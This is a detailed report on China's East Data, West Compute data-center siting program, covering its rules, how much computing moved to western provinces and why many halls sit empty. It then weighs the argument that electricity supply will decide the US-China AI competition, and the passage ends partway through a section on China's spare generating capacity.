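# China's "East Data, West Compute" project and the argument that electricity decides the AI competition

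## What East Data, West Compute is and why China began it

East Data, West Compute (东数西算) is a Chinese national program that steers new data centers toward eight designated regions, so that computers in western provinces with ample land and power can store and process data from the east. The government launched it in February 2022. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* reports that most Chinese data centers were then on the eastern seaboard, around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the Pearl River Delta. The west, however, had more than 70% of the country's renewable resources, including over 85% of the wind and about 90% of the solar, according to *共铸国云 智领未来* (2023) by China Telecom's cloud subsidiary, 天翼云.

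The program's planners were responding to three problems: data centers' growing electricity use, wind and solar power with too few buyers nearby, and poverty in inland provinces. People who expect electricity to decide the AI competition between China and the United States later began citing the program as evidence of a Chinese advantage.

### Sending data instead of electricity

China already sends large amounts of western electricity east over long-distance lines, which are expensive and lose some of the power on the way. Computing's inputs and results can both travel through optical fiber, so planners can instead put data centers next to western wind farms and move the data rather than the electricity.

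Sun Wei, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning body, compared the program with the country's water diversion and power transmission schemes in an interview quoted in Baxtel's *China approves ten data center clusters*. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, adds the west-east gas pipelines and counts East Data, West Compute as the fourth such transfer. The comparison fits the program's scale and state direction but slightly overstates its usefulness, because a distant computer, unlike delivered water, is useful only if it has the right chips and software for the task and returns the answer in time.

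### From planning papers to a national program

The idea took about two years to pass through the bureaucracy. In March 2020 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, called for faster construction of 5G networks and data centers. In May the NDRC announced plans for about ten regional data center clusters. Lv gives both dates in *Current Development and related policies of energy efficiency in China's data centres*. According to Hanso, a pilot began that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. At the end of the year the NDRC and three other agencies, responsible for cyberspace, industry and energy, issued joint guidance on a national system of data centers. China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* identifies this guidance as the program's first formal appearance.

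The detailed design followed in May 2021 in *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, the implementation plan for computing hubs. In it, the agencies named the eight regions, gave each a role and set the first limits on network delay. The NDRC then approved four hubs in December 2021 and four in February 2022, according to Smolaks's *China's Economic Planners Launch Four More National Data Center Clusters* (2022). An NDRC official announced the start of construction on February 17, 2022, according to Global Times' *China approves 10 national-data center clusters for greater computing power* (2022).

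Since October 2023 a new National Data Administration has handled much of the coordination. At the end of that year five ministries issued further guidance, document 1779, whose title pairs the program with a broader goal, an integrated national computing network. *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2024) includes this guidance in the background to its index of the hubs. Under a follow-up plan of 2025, *算力互联互通行动计划*, officials aim to link public computing resources across the country through common standards by 2028. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the approach and commits the government to siting green electricity and computing together, in wording that the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) quotes.

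AI was a small part of the original design. The hub plan appeared a year and a half before ChatGPT and was mainly meant for cloud storage, video and industrial data. But by 2024, ministries were telling provinces to speed up energy reviews for AI computing centers of national importance and to guarantee their electricity supply.

### Eight hubs, ten clusters

The eight regions are called hubs. They contain ten smaller sites, called clusters, that the planners marked out for the large data centers.

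| Hub | Clusters | Part of China |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | East |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | East |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | East |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | West |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | West |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | West |
| Gansu | Qingyang | West |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | West |

Three of the hubs, with four of the clusters, are in the east. A new data center in Wuhu, about 300 kilometers from Shanghai, counts toward the program's totals just as one in Gansu does, so growth "in the hubs" is not necessarily growth in the west. The Chengdu-Chongqing hub is in the west, but it has tens of millions of residents, and the agencies grouped it with the eastern hubs in the hub plan as a place of heavy local demand.

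### Which work can move

Latency, the delay before data sent over a network arrives, grows with distance. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a signal from Shanghai takes 7 or 8 milliseconds to reach Guizhou, roughly 1,500 kilometers away. Routers and indirect cable routes add to the delay.

In the hub plan, the agencies sorted work by how much delay it can tolerate. High-frequency trading, connected vehicles, virtual reality and smart factories should use data centers inside the city, with a one-way delay of at most 10 milliseconds. The clusters should handle very large volumes of data and support industrial networks, telemedicine and video calls, within 20 milliseconds. The clusters in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia should give priority to work that doesn't need an immediate response, such as back-office processing, offline analysis, storage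 and backup. China Telecom had already divided its sites along similar lines in 2020, with Guizhou and Inner Mongolia as its national bases for storage and offline analysis, according to 天翼云 (2022).

AI work falls on both sides of this division. Training builds a model from data, while inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The agencies listed AI inference among the frequent, real-time uses and did not mention training. But training meets their own test for work that can go west, because a run may last weeks and no user is waiting for a reply. The delay that matters in training is between chips, so the chips need to be close to each other but not to a big city.

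Some inference can move west too, because a chatbot may take several seconds to write an answer and a user will hardly notice another 20 milliseconds. In *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), Chongqing's government backs building clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips in Xinjiang, farther west than any of the eight hubs, to serve as low-cost "token factories" (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). Work that needs the fastest replies has stayed local. *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI* (Lin, 2025) describes a separate plan for millisecond computing within cities, which the industry ministry backed in 2025.

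### The rules

The official 20-millisecond limit applies to clusters in both the east and the west, though the agencies qualified it with the words "in principle". The industry ministry's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* added tighter goals of 5 milliseconds within a hub and 1 millisecond within a city.

For energy efficiency the planners use power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, roughly the Chinese average in 2021, cooling and other overheads add half again to the computers' own consumption. Getting down to 1.2 cuts the total bill by a fifth for the same computing, and cool western air makes that easier. The limits have tightened several times:

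- In late 2021, in *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, planners wanted new large data centers to average below 1.3 by 2025, and below 1.25 in the hubs.
- For the program itself the NDRC separated east from west in 2022, with limits of 1.25 and 1.2, as Hanso reports from an NDRC article.
- In July 2024, in *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the government set 1.25 for new large data centers anywhere by the end of 2025 and 1.2 for projects in any hub. Eastern hubs thus lost their easier limit.

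Rack occupancy is the share of a data center's equipment racks that are in use. An official glossary, *名词解释*, treats it as the measure of a data center's utilization, although a full rack may hold servers that do very little. The technology site BestHub gives a floor of 65% for data centers in the hubs, a figure often repeated in accounts of the program, but the national plans set lower ones. In late 2021 planners wanted western utilization to rise from 30% to more than 50% by 2025, which shows how empty many western sites already were before the launch. The 2024 plan set a target of 60% for the whole country by the end of 2025. The strongest rule is that a locality should not plan new clusters or large data centers if its data centers that have run for at least a year average below 50%.

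The 80% green power requirement also comes from the 2024 plan and covers new data centers in the hubs from the end of 2025. In March 2025, officials said they wanted to raise the share further, 齐 reported in *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例*. Operators can raise their share by trading green certificates, each of which records that a renewable plant fed a unit of electricity into the grid. A data center can therefore report a high green share while drawing on coal plants at night. Lv found that thermal power remained the main source for China's data centers.

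Under the project's siting rules, new large data centers should in principle go to the clusters, and local governments may not offer land or tax favors to data centers outside the hubs. Approved projects inside the clusters can get help with energy-use allowances, the quotas Chinese governments use to ration energy among projects. The 2024 plan's target is for at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity to be in the hubs by the end of 2025, with no separate targets for east and west.

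### What the planners wanted

The most straightforward of the official aims is cheap power. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimates that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's running costs, according to the news site 环球网. A China Mobile manager in Qingyang told 中国电子报 that the company pays 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour at its site there, which is 0.2 to 0.3 yuan below eastern prices, a discount of a third or more. The manager estimated that this saves more than ten million yuan a year for every 10,000 PFLOPS of capacity, but China Mobile is selling space at the site and so has a reason to promote the savings.

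A PFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations per second, and a thousand of them make an EFLOPS. China's data centers had about 130 EFLOPS in total at the launch, according to 环球网. Such totals are comparable only at the same numerical precision, because many AI chips perform several times as many calculations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) as on 32-bit numbers (FP32). Hanso's table of the hubs lists Ningxia's total at FP16 and Zhangjiakou's at FP32.

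Planners also hoped to find buyers for surplus wind and solar power. Western plants at times produce more than local customers can use or the lines can carry away. By February 2026 wind and solar made up over 64% of Gansu's installed capacity, which is the most its plants can deliver at one moment. Their share of the electricity produced over a year is smaller, because panels stop at night and turbines slow in calm weather. China Mobile's Qingyang site, for example, has a wind and solar base of 2 gigawatts (GW). If that base ran at a fifth of its capacity on average, a plausible figure for such a mix, it would supply an average of 0.4 GW over the year. A data center needs power around the clock, so storage or other plants must fill the gaps. In 2024 the government made stable backup power a condition for placing data centers alongside renewable plants.

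The project was meant to ease the strain that data centers put on the east. According to 天翼云, data centers used 216.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2021, about 2.6% of national consumption, and researchers at a government environmental institute expected them to use 350 billion by 2025. Most of the servers were near the coastal cities, so most of that growth would have fallen on grids, land and water supplies already strained by other users. Moving storage and offline work inland would leave room in the east for the services that had to stay there.

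The last aim was to develop the poorer provinces. Groenewegen-Lau's *Oceans of data lift all boats* reports that Ningxia planned to expand from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025, and that the city of Zhongwei relocated farmers to make way for an industrial park. A finished data center employs few people, which may be why planners also urged western regions to take on related work that is more labor-intensive, such as cleaning and processing data.

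### Who pays and who builds

The NDRC and the National Data Administration set the program's direction, provincial governments run the hubs, and companies build most of the data centers. According to Hanso, the largest investors include the three state telecom carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) and private companies such as Huawei and Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese arm. Tencent has invested in Guizhou and Ningxia, and Alibaba in Zhangjiakou. Central government funds and very long-term treasury bonds help finance the wider data infrastructure. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, said that direct investment in the eight hubs had exceeded 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024 and had brought total investment to over 200 billion yuan.

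Local governments contribute mainly through land, power and permits. Gansu directed its large data centers to Qingyang in *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (甘肃省人民政府办公厅, 2022). Inner Mongolia's government promised data centers low-cost electricity in *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024). It also promised renewable energy quotas to AI computing centers with at least 10 billion yuan of investment and more than 10,000 PFLOPS of computing power.

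The carriers have their own reasons to take part. They own the fiber the program depends on, and the program gives them a way into a cloud market in which Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei held around 75%. Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?* tracked completed and planned investment in each cluster and found that China Mobile and China Telecom were the top operators, followed by Huawei.

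## How much has been built, and how much of it is in the west

Officials reported 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment in the eight hubs by mid-2024. In January 2025 they projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in data infrastructure over five years. Bloomberg reported that sum as a new plan in June 2026, but Trivium China, in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), traced it to the earlier announcement. By March 2026 China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of AI compute at FP16, with more than 80% of it in the eight hubs, according to the state-run broadcaster CGTN (2026).

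That share includes the three eastern hubs, so it doesn't measure a move west. It would be just as high if every new AI chip since 2022 had gone to those three.

Growth is also hard to measure from the official totals. Hanso reports that all of China's data centers had 268 EFLOPS, or 268,000 PFLOPS, in September 2024. That total is at FP32 and includes ordinary servers, while the 1.88 million PFLOPS eighteen months later is at FP16 and covers only AI compute, so the sevenfold difference between them doesn't measure growth. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 19.5 trillion calculations per second at FP32 and 312 trillion at FP16, so the same chip adds 16 times as much to an FP16 total. The totals can't simply be converted, because that ratio varies by chip. A better baseline is the National Data Administration's figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, given in CCPIT's *China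 ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). If the agency used FP16 there too, capacity grew by about 18% in the next three months.

### A count by building

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 facilities for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found over 24 GW of data center capacity in China as of September 2026. Capacity means the power the sites can supply, whether or not anyone is using it. About 20 GW more had completion dates, and companies had announced about 30 GW beyond that. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 GW at the end of 2026.

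Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a different total in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, an analysis for the consultancy Rystad Energy. They put installed capacity at 32 GW at the end of 2025 and expected it to reach 40 GW a year later. Part of the gap probably comes from how each firm treats small server rooms and finished buildings without equipment. The SemiAnalysis count has the advantage of being based on data for individual buildings, and SemiAnalysis notes that published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

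Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under 12 months because they face few power constraints, labor shortages or protests. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) puts construction time at 12 to 24 months in the United States and up to 30 in Europe. It also reports that a data center made from prefabricated modules can be ready in 100 days. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's finished capacity, nearly all of it rented, and the state telecom carriers own about a third.

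### The case that computing stayed near the eastern cities

*"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, a 2026 article by Irene and Nick for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the program sent some computing west but that most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Its main evidence is a 2025 ranking of provinces by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu are the top three, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, then Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Gansu and Ningxia, which each have a hub to themselves, are not in the top ten.

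Beijing's data centers reportedly spill over into Hebei, Shanghai's into the neighboring provinces, and Guangzhou's and Shenzhen's into cheaper parts of Guangdong. Recent projects fit this pattern. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Jiashan, a county on Shanghai's border, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data center with 15,000 PFLOPS. In July 2026, the city of Dongguan, between Guangzhou and Shenzhen, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park in one of its coastal towns.

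Irene and Nick think the planners misjudged what data centers need. Electricity may be 70% of running costs, but for AI, running costs are small next to the cost of chips and construction. They cite an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, also of ChinaTalk, that electricity is about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility.

A rough check supports them. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates from satellite images that one campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $8.4 billion. Qingyang's discount of 0.2 to 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save such a campus roughly $60 million to $100 million a year, or about 1% of its capital cost.

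Staffing is the other obstacle. Data centers need electricians, cooling specialists and network engineers, and a 2021 industry report cited in the ChinaTalk article placed 87.5% of China's data center workers in the north, east and south of the country. That figure is old, and Chinese statisticians usually include Inner Mongolia in "North China", so it is weak evidence about Inner Mongolia, the region that has grown fastest since. But in March 2026 a newspaper under the industry ministry still listed a shortage of skilled operators among the program's bottlenecks, along with eastern companies' reluctance to send their computing work west.

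### What "west" means, and what changed

A commenter on ChinaTalk wrote that "east" and "west" are more than compass directions in Chinese economic policy. "West" often means less-developed regions, and the program aims to move delay-tolerant work out of crowded coastal cities. *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, similarly describes the aim as having "less-developed inland regions" store and process data.

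On this reading, Zhangjiakou and Shaoguan count as successes because they are poorer than the cities they serve, while Jiashan and Dongguan do not because both are prosperous. The reply also gives little support to the claim that the program is a way to use western electricity, because a data center in northern Guangdong can use power from a western wind farm only if the grid carries it there.

Newer figures are a stronger answer to Irene and Nick. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometers from Beijing, a single development zone had 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 construction workers by October 2026, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Caixin Global reports that the city had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025. Companies may never spend much of that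 money, but electricity use is harder to inflate. Ulanqab's data centers used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and about 4 billion in the first half of 2026. The city expects them to use 9 billion in all of 2026, an average draw of about 1 GW.

AI training is the main reason for the change. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data center operations, told the Chinese outlet Yicai that clusters with thousands of chips used to be in the eastern hubs, but the largest have now mostly moved to western and thinly populated areas. Inference that needs quick answers is instead moving toward users. Wang's account appears in The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. Alibaba operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, so Wang isn't neutral, but Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, also found the largest clusters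 in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia.

Wang's explanation also avoids the objection about cost. AI racks use so much electricity that supply has become a bottleneck, so a company that needs several hundred megawatts at one site may go where it can get them, even if the price hardly matters.

The balance of computing appears to have shifted west since 2022. Inner Mongolia had 363,000 PFLOPS in August 2026, and Zhongwei, the cluster in Ningxia, had 283,100, according to China Economic Net's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). National AI compute was around 2.4 million PFLOPS by then if it kept growing at its early-2026 pace, which would give these two places a little over a quarter of it. In 2022, everywhere outside the east had a fifth of China's computing, by Irene and Nick's figure. The comparison is shaky because neither local report gives the numerical precision or separates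 AI compute from the rest, and the 2022 share covers all computing. Still, only a large error would erase the shift altogether.

Guizhou, a mountainous province in the southwest, has also kept building. It has dozens of data centers, including Huawei's largest, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Selvaraju and colleagues forecast that China will have 60 GW of data centers in 2030, with the share built for AI and other high-performance computing rising from 39% to 48%. They don't divide the total between east and west, but they estimate that companies have secured around 10 GW of projects in Ulanqab. If companies completed all of those by 2030, that one city would have about a sixth of the national total.

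A weaker form of the ChinaTalk argument still holds. Ulanqab, the western site that has grown most, is also one of the closest to a huge eastern city, and a signal takes only about 4 milliseconds to travel from there to Beijing and back. Much less has been built in Gansu.

### Empty halls during a shortage

Everlyn and colleagues found high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity in the same market. One reason is that Chinese operators designed most of their older data centers to rent a few racks each to many small customers, whose servers use little power. A rack in such a building draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a typical AI rack draws more than 30, according to the trade site Seetao.

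Suppose a hall has space for 1,000 racks and 6 megawatts of power. Ordinary servers at 6 kilowatts a rack would fill it. AI racks at 30 kilowatts each would use all the power after 200 racks and leave four-fifths of the space empty, if the cooling system could handle them. Rack occupancy can therefore be low in a building that has no electricity left to sell. A company that wants thousands of AI chips in one place also can't use spare racks scattered across many old halls.

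Many other halls are empty because nobody checked whether customers wanted them. Helen Fang, an HSBC analyst quoted in The Star's *Tech war* (2024), said that some government-backed companies had built data centers far from the largest cities or too small to be useful. Property investors looking for somewhere to put their money and officials seeking subsidies added to the construction, according to reporting that Hanso cites. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Irene and Nick describe one of these centers, which a state newspaper visited more than 20 kilometers outside a western city. Its servers filled less than half of the racks and ran at under 30% of their capacity.

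Customers of western data centers also have to pay for a connection to them. A private line of one gigabit per second from west to east costs about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some computing tasks the line makes up 75% of the total cost, according to a Beijing telecom industry association whose findings Hanso summarizes. At the Qingyang discount, a customer would need to run roughly 0.7 to 1.1 megawatts of equipment continuously before the savings on electricity covered the price of one such line. ByteDance can easily run that much equipment, but a small software company can't. The line is also slow for large jobs, taking more than nine days to move 100 terabytes at full speed.

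Indirect routes make the problem worse. Data from Qingyang, in eastern Gansu, travel west to Lanzhou and then back southeast to Xi'an before heading for the coast.

The association also found software problems. Data centers run different operating systems, and an application written for AI chips won't work on a cluster with only ordinary processors, so some eastern jobs can't run in the west. Many western sites ended up storing data instead, and Chinese analysts began to call the program "East Data, West Storage" (东数西存).

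In 2025 the association reported rack occupancy of 34% to 41% in three western clusters: Gui'an in Guizhou, Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia. Zhongwei had barely improved since 2021, when two-thirds of its capacity was idle, according to Groenewegen-Lau. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a reported rate of about 76% for Horinger, the Inner Mongolian cluster outside Hohhot. That rate is for a different place and a later year, so it doesn't prove that the other three have filled up. Zhongwei's computing capacity has grown a great deal since the 2025 report, but newer chips can raise capacity without filling many racks.

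Electricity use provides a cruder test for the whole country. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that data centers used 1.2% of China's electricity in 2025, or about 120 billion kilowatt-hours. That is an average of 14 GW, less than half of the 32 GW they count as installed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gives a higher figure of 166 billion kilowatt-hours for 2024, an average of 19 GW. Operators always keep some power in reserve, and buildings that opened late in the year used little, but these reasons probably don't explain the whole gap.

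### What officials have tried

The central government has started to restrain local builders. It already has a rule against new clusters in places with low occupancy. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) describes a rumor, still unconfirmed as of July 2026, that regulators had circulated guidance on which data centers local governments may build without national approval. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they find customers and install their equipment. This seems the best aimed of the measures because it removes the reason for building empty shells.

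Officials want a shared network that can send each job to a suitable existing data center. CGTN reports that by March 2026 a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72% of the country's AI compute. A connection lets the platform monitor a data center and offer it jobs, but it doesn't make the software compatible or the private line cheaper. The National Data Administration doesn't expect to complete the main national data infrastructure until 2029.

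Direct electricity supply has advanced further. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030 introduced "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a particular user over a dedicated line. Ma notes that the previous plan didn't mention it, and interprets the change as an attempt to find buyers for surplus renewable power. A government notice in May 2026 gave priority for such links to computing, according to Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure in latest energy plans*.

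In Zhongwei, a 0.5 GW solar farm began supplying a China Mobile data center directly that same month, and a 1.5 GW wind farm was due to join it in September. Their operator expects the two to cover the 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours a year that the cluster's existing and planned data centers need. That demand averages 0.26 GW, while the two farms have a combined capacity of 2 GW. The extra capacity helps on cloudy or calm days, but it can't meet the demand on a calm night.

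Local officials in Ulanqab say the land around the city's high-tech zone has room for about 10 GW of wind and solar, which could produce more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year. They consider this enough for future growth, and it would be more than three times what the city's data centers are expected to use in 2026. But Selvaraju and colleagues count 10 GW of data center projects there, which would use almost 88 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load. If companies build most of them, Ulanqab will need a lot of electricity from elsewhere, probably including coal plants.

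### What the host provinces gain

Guizhou is the usual example in this dispute because it started early and borrowed heavily. The Gui'an residents AFP interviewed for the Straits Times article were mostly pleased. They mentioned a better main road and two new universities, and one said neighbors could now find work nearby instead of leaving. AFP also noted that China tightly controls dissent over central policy.

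Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to researchers at DSET, a Taiwan-based institute. They conclude that data centers bring heavy spending on land and equipment but do little for local incomes. In 2024 Guizhou ranked 30th among Chinese provinces on debt relative to revenue and 27th on debt relative to GDP, with the most indebted provinces ranked last. Data centers account for only part of the debt, since the province also spent heavily on other infrastructure, and neither the wage figures nor the debt rankings show how much data centers contributed.

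*“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素* (董竹, 董思莹 and 马鹏飞, 2026) is more favorable, finding that the program increased companies' use of data, raised regional growth and reduced the imbalance between regions. The study treated the program's launch as a natural experiment and covered companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2014 to 2023, estimating each company's use of data partly from its annual reports. But its data end less than two years after the launch, before most of the AI construction and before anyone could know whether the new data centers would pay for themselves.

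Another ChinaTalk reader disputed that the program wronged poor provinces, arguing that they welcome such projects and might otherwise get no investment. That is fair where Alibaba or a state carrier puts up the money, but less so where a local government pays for a center that few customers use. The half-empty center outside the western city cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

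## The case that electricity will decide the competition

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office in October 2025 that a shortage of electricity threatened the American lead in AI. OpenAI's slogan for the letter was "Electrons are the new oil" (*Seizing the AI opportunity*, 2025). China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51 GW. Lehane called the difference the "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

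The full argument has four steps: a lack of power limits how fast the United States can add AI compute; China has power to spare; China can use the spare power to make up for weaker chips; and because the power is cheap, China's computing will be cheap too. Few supporters defend all four steps, and most supporters have something to gain from the argument.

### Who makes the argument

OpenAI stood to benefit directly from its proposals. It had six sites under way for Stargate, its data center program, and Lehane asked for faster permits and tax credits covering AI servers and data centers.

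Elon Musk made the same case at Davos in January 2026, saying that companies would soon be making more chips than they could turn on, "except for China", according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). His company xAI builds data centers in the United States, and Tesla sells solar panels and batteries. Fortune (2026) reported that he also complained about American tariffs on solar equipment in the same conversation.

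Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", pointing to Chinese energy subsidies and American regulation. Hours later, Huang softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Huang gave a fuller version a month later in a talk published as CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), describing AI as five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang said China has twice as much energy as the United States, but the United States is "generations ahead" on chips. This is a weaker claim than Huang's original prediction, since electricity is only one of the five layers. Nvidia also wants to sell chips in China, and a forecast that China will win anyway helps the case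 against export controls.

The most detailed version of this argument is *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing, and access to advanced chips as a secondary concern. OpenAI paid for the report.

Chinese state media have taken up OpenAI's phrase "electron gap". *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), published in China Daily, described the gap as a counterweight to American chip controls. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told the newspaper that cheap power could offer a way around the controls. China Daily is state-run, so it has an obvious reason to tell its readers that the controls will fail.

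Proponents of this argument usually present East Data, West Compute as the link between Chinese power plants and Chinese AI. The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China* opens with the program and calls it a cornerstone of Xi Jinping's ambition to dominate AI. On this view, the program turns surplus power from western China into AI compute. If Ma is right that Beijing is looking for buyers for that power, the program is evidence that China has a surplus, but not that its planners expected electricity to win an AI race.

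### Whether power limits American growth

A new data center in northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, can wait up to seven years for electricity, according to CSIS. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that Texas's grid operator forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028. It also reports that PJM, which runs the grid between Chicago and New Jersey, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand.

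The forecasts for the end of the decade are worse. Morgan Stanley predicts that American data centers will be 44 GW short of power by 2028, Zheng reports. A Goldman Sachs analyst said that almost all US grids will lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). The AI developer Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called this a significant challenge. Anthropic supports export controls, so it has no reason to understate the importance of chips.

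Works in Progress accepts that power is the bottleneck. It argues that America has enough electricity but cannot connect it fast enough. Before a power plant or a large customer joins the grid, the operator must simulate its effects and work out which lines need upgrading. Requests are cheap and operators take them in order of arrival, so developers file many for projects they never intend to build. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they filed since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of the projects behind it in the queue. The median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

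CSIS, by contrast, finds effectively no spare capacity in the country. The two claims are compatible because they concern different hours of the year. Utilities build for the few hours when demand peaks, and little capacity is left over then. In most other hours, a lot of equipment is idle. In Texas, for example, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024.

A data center that could cut back during the peaks would therefore need much less new generation. Ostrovsky's overview for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), reports that data centers could free 76 GW by giving up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, or about 22 hours of full operation, at the right times. Long and Lee's *Bridging the Gap* (2025) puts the available slack at 76 to 126 GW for pauses of a few hours each. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. But S&P Global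 reports that an Nvidia design cut consumption by 25% during grid emergencies without interrupting critical work.

If the main problem is connecting plants to the grid, building 100 GW of new plants a year would mostly make the queue longer. Lehane partly allows for this in his letter, since many of its requests concern transmission lines and faster connections.

So far the delays have not stopped construction. In early 2026 news outlets reported that half of the American data center capacity due that year would be late or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, replied that over six months SemiAnalysis's own forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for rented space. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts,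 but it checks them against satellite images and local filings, while the news outlets' figure came from a data set made up largely of announcements.

Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge the grid problem and report connection waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Developers avoid the waits by buying land that already has a connection, paying for a utility's new plant or generating power on site. On-site power can also be delayed. Oracle's campus in New Mexico has no gas pipeline, and SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029 instead of 2027.

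Epoch AI's researchers also doubt that power will hold the United States back. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky says American supply will "probably" keep up, even if AI data centers need 100 GW by 2030. Energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford an expensive way of powering them. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

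Local opposition may be harder to overcome by spending money. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues had dismissed earlier moratoriums because most covered places with few serious projects. Maine, for example, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts planned. Many of the November measures may also cover places with few serious projects. Still, opponents often object to higher electricity bills, and the cost of reserving future capacity in PJM rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, so a tight grid and local opposition reinforce each other.

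Power constraints have made American growth slower and more expensive, but SemiAnalysis still expects 56 GW by the end of 2026, more than twice the capacity it found in China in September. The forecasts of serious shortages are for 2028 and later, and they assume that companies and grid operators will adapt slowly.

### Whether China has power to spare

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, more than the 429 GW cited in OpenAI's letter. Since 2021 it has added more capacity than the United States has in its entire history, according to Energy Connects. The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to add another 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States.

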